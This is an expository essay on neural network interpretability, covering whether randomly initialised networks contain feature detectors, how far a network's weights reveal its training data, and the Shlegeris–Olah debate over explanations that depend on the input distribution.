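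Nasr and colleagues used seven images for each combination of number and style, and 9.6 per cent of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer qualified as number detectors. When Zhang and Wu ran the same test on an untrained copy, 12.8 per cent qualified. The share fell quickly as they added images. In the trained network it was about 2 per cent with 20 images per combination and zero with 80. Zhang and Wu concluded that the original finding came from using too few images.

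False positives for number can't be the whole explanation, because a unit unaffected by number should pass that part of the test only about 1 per cent of the time. The requirement that style make no difference is probably more important, because a small test can easily miss an effect of style that a larger one would usually find. Many of these units probably responded to a property such as dot size or density, which varied with number in some of the images.

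A later experiment by Gwangsu Kim and colleagues tried to separate number from such cues. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the responses of number-selective units in random networks were enough to compare the numbers of objects in images, even when total area or dot size was misleading. The researchers traced the tuning to earlier units whose activity only rises or only falls as the number grows. Suppose one such unit gives 0, 2 and 3 for few, several and many objects, while another gives 3, 2 and 0. A unit that adds them gives 3, 4 and 3, so it responds most strongly to "several". Random weights can easily produce sums like this, so the tuning can arise without any part of the network counting.

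Tuning to number is also less orderly in untrained networks than in trained ones. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that number-selective units in an untrained network mostly preferred numbers near the ends of the tested range, and that their responses varied more than after training. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* reports that untrained networks could not distinguish numbers at all in realistic computer-generated scenes. They seemed to encode simple visual statistics of the scene, while networks trained to recognise objects did encode number.

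These units also may not be early versions of trained ones. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* found that the units tuned to number before a network was trained on number were not critical to the representations that formed during training.

### Random layers with trained embeddings

The vectors that represent tokens and their positions at the start of a transformer are called embeddings. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only these and the output weights that produce the final predictions, and left the two layers in between at their random starting values. They used four tasks:

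- adding two numbers modulo 199
- finding a marker earlier in a sequence and returning the value that followed it, known as needle-in-a-haystack
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced

The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts. The width is the length of the vectors that pass between layers.

| Task | Random layers, width 1024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
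|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random networks performed every task perfectly, and some appeared to use familiar procedures. In the haystack task, one head in the first layer attended from each value to the marker before it, and one in the second layer attended from the final marker to the matching value. This is much like the two-step pattern of an induction head. For modular addition, the trained embeddings formed circles, and Zhong and Andreas think, based on two summary measures, that the network multiplied positions on the circle instead of averaging them.

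Training only the output weights reduced accuracy to 0.4 per cent on new modular additions, 17.7 per cent on the haystack task, 27.3 per cent on decimal addition and 92.3 per cent on brackets. Training only the input embeddings gave perfect results on the last three tasks but 1.2 per cent on modular addition. So the input embeddings usually had to be chosen to suit the particular random layers before a simple readout could find the answers.

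Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. The embeddings confine the activity to a few directions in which the random layers happen to do something useful. In the modular addition network, ten directions accounted for 64 per cent of the variation after the first layer. The ten most variable units accounted for only 3 per cent, so someone looking for a small subset of units would miss the algorithm.

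Useful directions are also easier to find for simple computations. A random transformer of width 512 could imitate very narrow target networks, but its error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32. On a collection of children's stories, an otherwise random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters performed only as well as a fully trained one with about 0.7 million.

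Zhong and Andreas infer that if even random models can carry out structured algorithms, inspecting weights without looking at behaviour on natural data may be a fundamentally limited way to characterise what a model has learned. This is clearly right for the layers they left untrained, because one could train one set of embeddings for addition and another for brackets around the same random layers, and both networks would share those layers exactly.

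But the embeddings are weights too, and the circles are visible in them without running the network. The inference is therefore a stronger argument against inspecting only the middle layers than against inspecting all the weights. Zhong and Andreas found the induction-like pattern by watching attention during runs, and they did not test whether multiplying the embeddings with the random attention matrices would also reveal it.

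### Subnetworks that work without training

Another way to get useful behaviour from random weights is to delete some of them. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that large networks contain small subnetworks which train well on their own. A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave a method for finding them. It attaches a score to every connection and works as follows:

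1. In each layer, keep the connections with the highest scores, up to a fixed percentage, and ignore the rest.
2. Run this subnetwork on labelled images.
3. Raise or lower each connection's score according to whether using the connection would reduce the error.
4. Repeat with the new scores, without ever changing a weight.

A randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 contained a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but matched it on ImageNet. A randomly weighted ResNet-101 contained one that did better than a trained VGG-16.

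Ramanujan and colleagues explain why such subnetworks should exist with a simple calculation. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good trained network, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is close enough is roughly

(1 − q)^S

As a network gets wider, S grows so fast that this approaches zero. There are already about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ ways to keep exactly half of 1,000 weights. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share most of their weights, so it gives an intuition and not a proof.

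### Making one weight out of many random ones

According to Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Malach and colleagues gave the first proof in 2020, showing that a sufficiently wide random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given network of half its depth. Pensia and colleagues then greatly reduced the width required by using the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

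Suppose the target is a single weight of 0.5, and we want to get within ε = 0.001 of it by adding up some of n random numbers drawn evenly from −1 to 1. There are 2ⁿ subsets to choose from. Their sums form an approximate bell curve whose width grows only as √n, so the expected number of subsets close enough to the target is about

2ⁿ × 2ε × √(3/(πn))

This ignores a small correction for 0.5 not being exactly at the centre of the curve. With 10 random numbers, about 0.6 subsets come close enough on average, and with 20, about 440 do. Each extra number roughly doubles the count, so halving the permitted error requires only about one more number. The required n therefore grows like log(1/ε). Lueker proved in 1998 that with n of this order, a suitable subset exists with high probability, which the average alone does not guarantee.

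In a network, each random number is the product of the two weights on a route through a hidden unit. Suppose unit i multiplies the input x by aᵢ, applies the rectified linear function, and multiplies the result by bᵢ. If x and aᵢ are both positive, this route contributes aᵢbᵢx. Keeping a set of these routes whose products aᵢbᵢ add up to about 0.5 gives nearly the same result as a single connection of weight 0.5. If x is negative, only routes with negative aᵢ are active, so a second set must be chosen from those. The products aren't evenly distributed, but a similar counting argument applies.

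For a target matrix with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, the number of hidden units needed is

n ≥ C d₁ log(2d₁d₂/ε)

where C is a fixed constant whose value the theorem leaves open. The target matrix must not lengthen any vector, and the input can have length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − ε, some choice of deletions then gives an error no larger than ε.

Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to attention. They showed that a wide enough random attention layer contains an approximation of any given attention layer with the same input dimension, including an induction head. The proof uses the fact that attention multiplies the query and key weights together, and likewise the value and output weights. Each entry of these products is a sum of many random terms, so deleting some weights can leave terms that add up to roughly the desired value. Deleting entries from a single random matrix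 can't reproduce an arbitrary matrix, because each entry can only keep its random value or become zero. The result also covers complete transformers without normalisation layers, which rescale activations. In experiments, the error fell exponentially as the hidden dimension grew.

### What the search supplies

The logarithm also shows that the information about the target comes from the choice of which random numbers to keep. Reaching every weight between −1 and 1 to within ε requires at least 1/ε different sums. Choosing which of n random numbers to keep gives at most 2ⁿ sums, so n must be at least log₂(1/ε), which is about 10 for an error of 0.001. Writing down the weight itself to that precision takes the same number of bits. In the example with 20 random numbers, picking out one of the 440 suitable subsets from about a million takes 11 bits.

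Nearly all the information about the target therefore comes from the choice of which numbers to delete. Deleting different ones from the same 20 could just as well have produced −0.3. Likewise, a sufficiently wide random network contains some subnetworks that detect trees, others that detect coral, and others that respond to everything except trees. In Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments, the information about objects came from the labelled images used to set the scores.

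A list of which weights to keep in a network with n weights can carry up to n bits of information. Choosing which 500 of 1,000 weights to keep provides about 995 bits, while the match of eight edge filters at one placement had only 98.7 bits of surprise. A match is no longer improbable when the search has this much freedom.

Deleting the other connections also changes what the network does. Suppose the chosen subset of 20 random numbers adds up to the target, 0.5. Restoring the deleted numbers gives the sum of all 20, which has a standard deviation of about 2.6 and hardly depends on the target. So a random network does not detect trees when it runs as a whole, even if deleting some of its connections would leave a subnetwork that does. In a trained network, a working detector sends its signal while everything else is still connected.

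Trained embeddings add information in a similar way. In the bracket task, Zhong and Andreas trained 90,112 numbers and left about 25 million at random. In a separate test, a random transformer of width 128 memorised 0.41 bits of arbitrary associations per trained number. At that rate, the bracket embeddings could hold about 37,000 bits, so training could find structure that any one setting of the embeddings would have as little as a 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing. Recognising balanced brackets probably takes far less information, but with that much freedom, success after training the embeddings is poor evidence that a typical random network contains the algorithm. Flexible implementation maps matched random language models for much the same reason.

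The embeddings could not solve these tasks alone, because only attention can move information between positions. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain sum over earlier tokens, accuracy on the haystack task was about 18 per cent. The random layers provide many ways to combine information, and training selects from them.

Finding the face units takes hardly any search. About one unit in 173 qualified, so picking one out takes only 7.4 bits of information. Nobody adjusted the inputs or deleted connections, so the preference for faces was already present in the random network. In this respect the face units are the best counterexample of the three, although they show only a preference.

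### When the rarity claim holds

Whether random networks contain detectors depends on what counts as containing one:

| What "contains a detector" means | Finding in random networks | Rarity claim |
|---|---|---|
| A unit prefers one kind of object on average in one set of images | Many units for faces, and some for 39 of 1,000 ImageNet classes | False for some objects |
| The preference is strong and holds for new images | None in 20 networks | Plausible, but the sample is too small to show extreme rarity |
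| The network does the task after someone trains its embeddings and output weights | Reliable at width 1024 on four simple tasks | False for those tasks |
| A subset of connections does the task after someone deletes the rest | Almost certain if the network is wide enough | False |
| The wiring closely matches a pattern chosen beforehand, and the detector works in the intact network | At most about 10⁻¹⁹ expected copies for the eight edge filters, at a cosine of 0.9 | True for patterns this specific |

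The last meaning is probably closest to what Jenner had in mind, since his tree detector is a part that the network uses. But it is the hardest to establish in a trained network. Bau and colleagues labelled their tree units by where they responded in photographs, without working out the wiring behind them. Anyone who calls those units tree detectors has to apply the same response test to random networks, and can't use the tiny probability of a particular wiring as evidence that tree detectors are rare there. Using that probability would first require tracing how the unit recognises trees, as Olah and colleagues did for curves.

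## What a structure says about the training data

Suppose someone has found a working tree detector in an image network, and that random networks almost never contain one. Chance is then a poor explanation, but three others remain. The network may have learned the detector from data with trees, it may have learned it from data without trees, or a designer may have written it into the weights. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation after the discovery is proportional to

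prior probability × probability of finding the detector if the explanation is true

The figures below are invented. They describe an auditor who has downloaded a network and knows little about where it came from.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of finding a tree detector | Product | Probability after finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data with trees | 50% | 80% | 0.4 | 95.2% |
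| Trained on data without trees | 48% | 4% | 0.0192 | 4.6% |
| A designer planted the detector | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Random weights | 1.9% | 1 in a billion | 0.00000000002 | 5 in 100 billion |

Comparing the first two rows gives the rule in its odds form:

(50/48) × (80/4) ≈ 21

So the odds that the data had trees are about 21 to 1. If training without trees produced detectors 40 per cent of the time instead of 4, the odds would be only about 2 to 1. The last row, for random weights, has little effect on the odds. Even if one random network in 1,000 had a detector, the probability that this network's weights are random would be below 0.005 per cent, so the case for trees would be almost no stronger if detectors were rarer in random networks.

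An auditor's conclusion can depend heavily on the prior. Most large collections of outdoor photographs include trees, so an auditor who knows that a network learned from such photographs should expect trees before looking at any weights. Failing to find a detector is weaker evidence than finding one. With these figures, a failed search divides the odds by about 5 (a factor of 20/96), whereas finding a detector multiplies them by 20. In practice a failed search is even weaker evidence, because superposition can hide a detector.

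The prior probability that a structure was planted depends on the setting. One in a thousand may be reasonable for an ordinary public model, but not for a puzzle or a safety test. Other features of the weights can also help determine whether a structure was planted, as the integers did in the network that computed MD5.

### Training without the object

The most important number in the table is the 4 per cent, and the direct way to estimate it is to train many networks on data without trees. In the closest experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the faces from ImageNet, and all six of their AlexNets still had channels that preferred faces. If fewer than 61 per cent of such networks had these channels, finding them in all six would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Finding such a channel can therefore multiply the odds that the data contained faces by at most about 1/0.61, or 1.6.

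That limit applies to a fairly weak test for face channels, one architecture and one set of images. A test that required a much stronger preference for faces would probably do better, but setting the threshold would require more normal networks than the one AlexNet in the comparison. The features learned without faces were still useful for telling faces apart. When Xu and colleagues replaced the final layers and trained the new ones to distinguish 133 people, the network first trained without faces was more accurate than the normal one.

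### Reading the training classes from the weights

One can also estimate the ratio by training a model on the weights of many networks whose training data are known. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) started from SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier with 1.2 million weights. He reset the last 400,000 weights to random values and retrained them to distinguish one ImageNet class from the other 999. He did this 60,000 times, then trained a transformer to identify the chosen class from the retrained weights.

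At first, the reader's top ten predictions included the right class for 47 per cent of new networks. Atkinson then added up to 400 copies of each training network, with the units and their connections in a different order. This raised the figure to 86.2 per cent, and the reader's first prediction was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time with ten guesses and 0.1 per cent with one.

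The reader did worse on networks that had learned to recognise two classes. Its top ten guesses included at least one of the two classes for 56 per cent of these networks, against 2 per cent by chance, but included both for only 8.1 per cent. Atkinson also shuffled units without moving their connections to match, which should destroy a network's behaviour. The reader's accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so its guesses depended partly on overall statistics of the weights.

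It recovered a label. Each network had to separate its class from all the others, so a network that picked out one breed of dog and one that picked out volcanoes were trained on images from the same thousand classes, and differed in which images counted as a "yes".

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, varied the images as well. They trained about 1,000 copies of each of four large image models, each copy on 50 classes chosen at random from the 100 in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Their reader, ProbeX, uses one layer's weights to predict whether each of the 100 classes was in the training data, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

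Two follow-up papers improved the scores. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) added measurements of how similar a layer's rows and columns are to each other. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) subtracted a shared set of weights before reading the rest. The middle column below gives the scores that Shin and colleagues report for the earlier method.

| Original model | Horwitz and colleagues | Heo and colleagues | Shin and colleagues |
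|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 84.2% | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| Vision transformer trained with labels | 88.5% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 76.5% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| DINO, trained without labels | 70.5% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

If these accuracies hold equally for classes that were present and classes that were absent, a verdict of "this class was present" multiplies the odds that it was by about 36 (97.3/2.7) for the ResNet family, but only by about 4 (79.1/20.9) for DINO.

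All of this depends on the networks having started from the same weights. Horwitz and colleagues trained 500 small networks from separate random starts, and another 500 from a single network that had already made one pass over some other classes. Each network learned 25 classes out of 50. A simple linear reader was right 84.4 per cent of the time for the networks with a shared start and 50.2 per cent for the others, which is no better than guessing. Shin and colleagues explain the advantage with a subtraction. If W₀ is the shared start and Δ is the change that further training made, then for two networks A and B

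W_A − W_B = (W₀ + Δ_A) − (W₀ + Δ_B) = Δ_A − Δ_B

If two networks are trained from the same starting weights, subtracting one network's final weights from the other's cancels the start and leaves a difference that reflects how their training differed. If they began from different starting weights, the result also includes the difference between those weights, which contains no information about the data.

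Models often share a starting point in practice. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 public models and found that half descended from 20 ancestors. But subtracting the ancestor's weights also removes whatever the ancestor learned. If the ancestor's training data included a million trees and the copy's 50 classes include none, the right answer on this benchmark is "no trees", even though the network may still contain the ancestor's tree detector. The readers learn which differences in the weights go with which classes. They don't look for detectors, and nobody has to know what computation those differences carry out.

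Models trained to read another network's weights can identify classes that were absent from their own training, at least for image generators. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion, each on five to ten pictures from one ImageNet class, and trained ProbeX to match each copy's weights to a text description of its class. For copies from 30 classes not used to train ProbeX, it picked the right description 89.8 per cent of the time, against 3.3 per cent by chance. With 150 such classes its accuracy was 50.5 per cent, and Shin and colleagues later reached 98.5 per cent.

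### Rebuilding the images

Another way to learn about the data is to make the network produce examples. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced a method called DeepInversion, which starts from an image of random pixels and a chosen class, such as "volcano". It repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce a weighted sum:

error in predicting the class + roughness of the image + Σ (distance from the stored mean + distance from the stored variance)

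The last term runs over the network's layers. During training, many image networks keep a running mean and variance of each channel's activations, which they later use to rescale the activations. DeepInversion looks for images whose activations have the same means and variances.

Yin and colleagues used a ResNet-50's weights and its stored means and variances to generate images, then tested them on four other ImageNet classifiers. These classifiers identified the intended class for 80 to 94 per cent of the images, compared with 7 to 28 per cent when the method did not use the stored means and variances. Those values summarise the training data and are saved in the same file as the weights, so the result is weaker evidence of what the learned weights alone reveal. The method needs no real images, but it has to run the network thousands of times.

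The pictures included surroundings that were not in any label. The one for "volcano" had a forest below the mountain, which is a hint that the training photographs of volcanoes also showed trees.

Yin and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on 140,000 of these generated images. It classified real ImageNet photographs with 73.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.3 per cent for the network that supplied the images. A tree detector in the new network would be a product of training and would probably be quite specific, but the training data would contain no photographs of trees.

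Under favourable conditions, training images can be recovered almost exactly. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) describes recovering the 100 photographs used to train a small two-layer network from its trained weights and the last layer's starting weights. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves a limit on a related kind of reconstruction. Someone who knows nothing else about the data can't distinguish the real training set from infinitely many others that fit the weights equally well, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. One way to construct an alternative set is to merge two examples into one or split one into two.

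Suppose a simplified unit's weights start at zero and training adds each image to them once. One image has a trunk in its lower half and is blank above, and another has foliage in its upper half and is blank below. Together they leave exactly the same weights as a single picture of a tree, so the unit ends up with a perfect template of a tree even though neither image shows a whole tree.

An approximate answer may be enough for an auditor. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of a reconstruction that produces cats and dogs, which reveals the kind of data used even if those particular animals weren't in it. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues searched public web text for documents that would move a language model's original weights towards its later ones. A news classifier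 trained on the documents they selected reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent for the benchmark. The selected documents provided much of the benefit of the real training text even though they were different, so the method is useful for copying a model but may mislead anyone trying to find out what text it was trained on.

The post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* describes a more informal experiment for judging whether an input resembles the training data. The method uses no training data, which is what "only model weights" means here, but it does run the network. It changes an image slightly and measures how far a middle layer's activations turn, using the cosine between the old and new activations. The reasoning is that training makes a network sensitive to differences among familiar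 inputs and lets it discard differences among unfamiliar ones, so a larger turn suggests a familiar input. The demonstration compared photographs with scribbled-on photographs, four pictures in all, and gave no accuracy. A commenter objected that a network could well be sensitive in some familiar regions and not in others. That objection seems right, and four pictures are too few to rule it out.

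### Learning to see from noise and fractals

If very different data produce the same structure, finding it is weak evidence of which data the network was trained on. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, trained networks on images generated by simple random processes. One process, called "dead leaves", covers the image with overlapping circles, triangles and rectangles. Another filters random noise until its colours and its mix of coarse and fine detail resemble those of photographs. A third uses the output of an image generator with random weights.

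Baradad and colleagues trained the networks to match different crops of the same image, then froze them and trained a linear classifier on top, using labelled ImageNet photographs.

| What the network learned from | Accuracy over 1,000 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Filtered noise | 35.3% |
| Untrained image generator | 38.1% |
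| Mixture of four synthetic sets | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

Features from networks that had never been trained on photographs gave more than half the accuracy that ImageNet features gave. The linear classifier was trained on photographs, however, and may have combined general-purpose features into a crude tree detector, so the table doesn't show that the frozen networks contained one.

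Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, studied what makes synthetic images useful for training. They scored images by how probable they are under a statistical model of real photographs, then compared the spread of scores in nine synthetic sets with the spread in ImageNet. Sets with a smaller mismatch produced better features, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between mismatch and feature quality. This measure ignores what the images depict, but the best sets came from generators trained on photographs, so the networks could have received some information about real objects that way.

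Number-selective units are not evidence of training, because untrained networks have them too. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a harder test that separates an untrained AlexNet from a trained one. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations to identify which of two pictures had the larger proportion of white dots, then tested it on pairs where that picture had fewer white dots. The classifier scored 49.9 per cent with the untrained network (chance is 50) and 60.6 per cent with the trained one. The trained network represented number and proportion along more clearly separate directions. Training on structured synthetic images produced a similar separation, so the separation is evidence of visual training but doesn't show that the training images were photographs.

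### Why later layers are more informative

In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) provide a rough measure of how much each part of a network depends on its data. They made each fractal by picking two to eight random combinations of rotating, stretching and shifting, applying them repeatedly to a point, and plotting where it landed. Each set of combinations defined one category. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort a million fractals into 1,000 categories, then trained it further on photographs while keeping some of its five stages unchanged.

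| Stages kept from fractals | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| First | 92.3% | 72.2% |
| First two | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| First three | 89.3% | 68.0% |
| First four | 82.7% | 56.2% |
| All five | 49.4% | 24.7% |

The first two stages worked nearly as well for photographs as for fractals. Keeping the last stage too was much more damaging, presumably because it had specialised in telling fractals apart. An edge filter is useful for almost any images with edges, so a network is about equally likely to learn one whether or not its training data contains trees. Finding one therefore barely changes the odds that the data contained trees.

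A tree detector requires several features in a particular arrangement, and training has less reason to produce that arrangement if nothing in the data rewards it. One can split the ratio of 20 in the first table into steps, each taking the previous ones as given. With invented figures again:

1 (edges) × 1.25 (bark-like texture) × 2 (branching shapes) × 8 (trunk below foliage) = 20

Most of the evidence comes from the last step. An auditor who treated the edge filters, the textures and the finished detector as separate discoveries and multiplied their likelihood ratios would count the same evidence several times.

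Early filters can sometimes indicate what a network was trained on. Kataoka and colleagues noticed that the first-layer filters of their network trained on fractals looked clearly different from those of networks trained on photographs. The exact form of the edge filters might distinguish the two kinds of data, given enough examples of each kind to compare, though their mere presence would not.

### What counts as trees in the data

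"The training data contained trees" can mean several things, and a tree detector is better evidence for some of them than for others. Bau and colleagues' scene classifier was trained on photographs of trees with no label for the trees. Atkinson's networks were trained on the same images with different labels. An auditor may need to know whether a company used certain photographs or what it trained the model to pick out, and the same tree detector might help with only one of those questions.

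The training data could also have been drawings, diagrams or patterns that merely look like trees. Kataoka and colleagues describe one of their fractal categories as a leaf. After further training on CIFAR-100, a network first trained on their fractals recognised only a few classes better than one first trained on ImageNet, including maple trees and pine trees. They suggest that repeated patterns within an image explain the fractal network's advantage. A branching fractal is not a photograph of a tree, though whether it is a tree is partly a matter of definition.

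The photographs of trees may instead have been in another network's training data. This network could have learned about trees from an ancestor's weights or from generated images, as in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Either way, there were photographs of trees somewhere in the history of the weights, so Jenner's inference is safer as a claim about that whole history than about the last dataset.

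Finally, the data may have contained only something that tends to appear with trees, such as a green, leafy texture. That texture could come from hedges and lawns, and a unit that responds to it would look like a tree detector on most holiday photographs.

### Detectors with the wrong name

Chris Olah imagines a researcher who finds a unit that responds to golden retrievers and calls it a golden retriever detector. The researcher later learns that the unit detects U-shaped floppy ears, which several kinds of dog have. Olah distinguishes this from a unit with several unrelated meanings, like the one that responds to both cat faces and cars. The floppy-ear unit detects only one thing, but the researcher misdescribed it.

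Mistaking a floppy-ear detector for a golden retriever detector can lead to a serious error about the training data. Suppose golden retriever detectors form in 60 per cent of networks whose data include that breed and in 3 per cent of networks whose data include only other dogs. Finding one would multiply the odds that the data included golden retrievers by 20. Floppy-ear detectors might form in 90 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second, because spaniels and beagles also have floppy ears, so finding one would multiply the odds by only 1.2. Starting from even odds, a researcher who made this mistake would be 95 per cent confident that the data included golden retrievers, when the evidence justified about 55 per cent.

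Comparing golden retrievers with cats and cars would not show whether the unit detects golden retrievers or just floppy ears, since both descriptions predict the same responses. The researcher would have to try spaniels, or golden retrievers with their ears hidden. The weights might also help, because a golden retriever detector should draw on units for fur colour and muzzle shape, which an ear detector doesn't need. But that check depends on the earlier units being labelled correctly. If the researcher can't tell which description is right, the unit supports only the weaker conclusion that the data probably contained animals with floppy ears, not that it contained golden retrievers.

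## How far the input distribution can be left out

A researcher would tell a golden retriever detector from a floppy-ear detector by showing the network some spaniels. Most of the methods described so far also involve running the network on chosen inputs. This might only be a convenience, as a computer program is easier to understand while it runs, or it might be unavoidable, because what a weight does can depend on which inputs occur together. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, disagreed about this in a public exchange.

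### Four strings

The exchange began with the one-layer transformers that Elhage and colleagues had described in 2021. They thought of each attention head as a collection of skip-trigrams, rules of the form

X … Y → Z

A rule of the form "X … Y → Z", such as "keep … in → mind", raises or lowers the score of Z as the next token when the current token is Y and X appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues wrote that one can read these rules from the weights without running the model.

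Shlegeris objected with a language that has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three characters and has to predict the fourth. Skip-trigrams that act independently can't do this. Suppose each of the first two characters adds a fixed amount, a, b, c or d, to the score of T minus the score of F, and Q adds k. The right answers require

- a + c + k > 0 and b + d + k > 0, for the strings that end in T
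- a + d + k < 0 and b + c + k < 0, for the strings that end in F

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a + b + c + d + 2k > 0. Adding those in the second line gives a + b + c + d + 2k < 0, which contradicts the first inequality.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task, because a head's attention to one token depends on the others. The head gives each token i a score sᵢ and then computes

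attention to token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

This formula is called softmax. The shares add up to 1, so a token with a much higher score than the rest takes nearly all the attention. Shlegeris gave his two heads these scores and effects:

| Token | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | none | 100,000 | none |
| B | 100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |
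| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |

After ACQ, the first head attends to C and raises T, while the second attends to A and adds nothing. After BCQ, the first head attends to B and adds nothing, while the second attends to C and raises F. The other two strings work the same way.

Someone who read the entries as separate rules would find "C … Q → T" in one head and "C … Q → F" in the other, with equal scores, and conclude that C makes no difference. B's score in the first head is also puzzling on its own, because it is the highest in its column, yet attending to B has no effect on the prediction. It only draws attention away from C and D. C's score of 0 is meaningful only relative to the other scores, high compared with A's and low compared with B's, since adding the same number to all five would leave the attention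 unchanged.

Shlegeris suggested that something similar could happen in a real language model. A head that suggests related nouns in news articles might switch off in Python code by attending strongly to programming keywords and adding nothing. He did not claim that models do this, but he reported an informal test in which skip-trigrams and pairs of adjacent tokens described a trained one-layer model "somewhat but not excellently". He concluded that researchers should accept that a model's internals depend on facts about its data, rather than try to avoid this.

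His example shows that one can't read the table's entries one at a time. The table still determines the output for every possible string, and computing that output requires no data, so the example doesn't show that the weights are insufficient. The difficulty is scale. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs and 3 × 10⁴⁰ sets of ten. Any readable summary has to leave out most combinations, and deciding which to leave out requires some knowledge of the data.

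### Olah's reply

Olah found the example clarifying. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but not that the competition could produce this behaviour. He still considered skip-trigrams a good way to understand one-layer models, and compared them to proteins that bind to each other with different strengths. A protein that binds strongly can block one that binds weakly, but this doesn't make a table of binding strengths wrong.

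He then distinguished two descriptions of the proteins. The table of binding strengths is a global description, while a list of which proteins block which in practice holds for a particular distribution. Anyone who has the table and knows which proteins will be present can work out the list, but the list isn't enough to reconstruct the table.

In Shlegeris's two-head example, the rule derived from the table of scores and effects depends on which inputs are considered. For his four strings, the rule is "T after AC or BD, otherwise F". For only the strings that begin with A, it simplifies to "T after C, F after D". The table also covers the input ABCQ, which neither rule does. On that input, the first head would attend to B and the second to A, so neither would add anything, and the network would favour neither T nor F.

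Olah wants global explanations, ones that hold across all inputs, because he wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those people have studied. One of his biggest worries is explanations that hold on a narrow distribution and fail elsewhere. Incomplete global explanations concern him much less. In what he describes as a very casual investigation in the early days of the AI company Anthropic, he studied how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions. He saw clear patterns at once. When he went back to the full range of training text, he found that the components he thought he understood also did other things, which were often their main function.

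He still wants to use some data, because they make the analysis easier and help to separate useful behaviour from mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found an attention head that supported both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". One set of its weights makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and another makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also supports "keep … in bay". Recognising this phrase as a mistake requires some knowledge of English, which the weights alone don't provide.

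Both would use data, but they differ over whether an explanation should depend on a distribution from the start or be matched to one afterwards. Jenner's intuition is closer to Olah's view. A global explanation would include the wiring of a tree detector, but showing that the detector is useful for recognising ski resorts also requires photographs.

### Interference weights

Every entry in Shlegeris's table has a purpose, but many connections in a network that relies on superposition do not. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

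Suppose a layer has to store three features, "tree", "boat" and "piano", in only two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If the next layer reads the features along the same directions, the effective connections between them are

| | From tree | From boat | From piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| To tree | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To boat | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
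| To piano | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

For a picture with only a tree, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Rectified linear units set the negative values to zero, so the result is correct. For a picture with a tree and a piano, the sums are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and both features come out at half strength.

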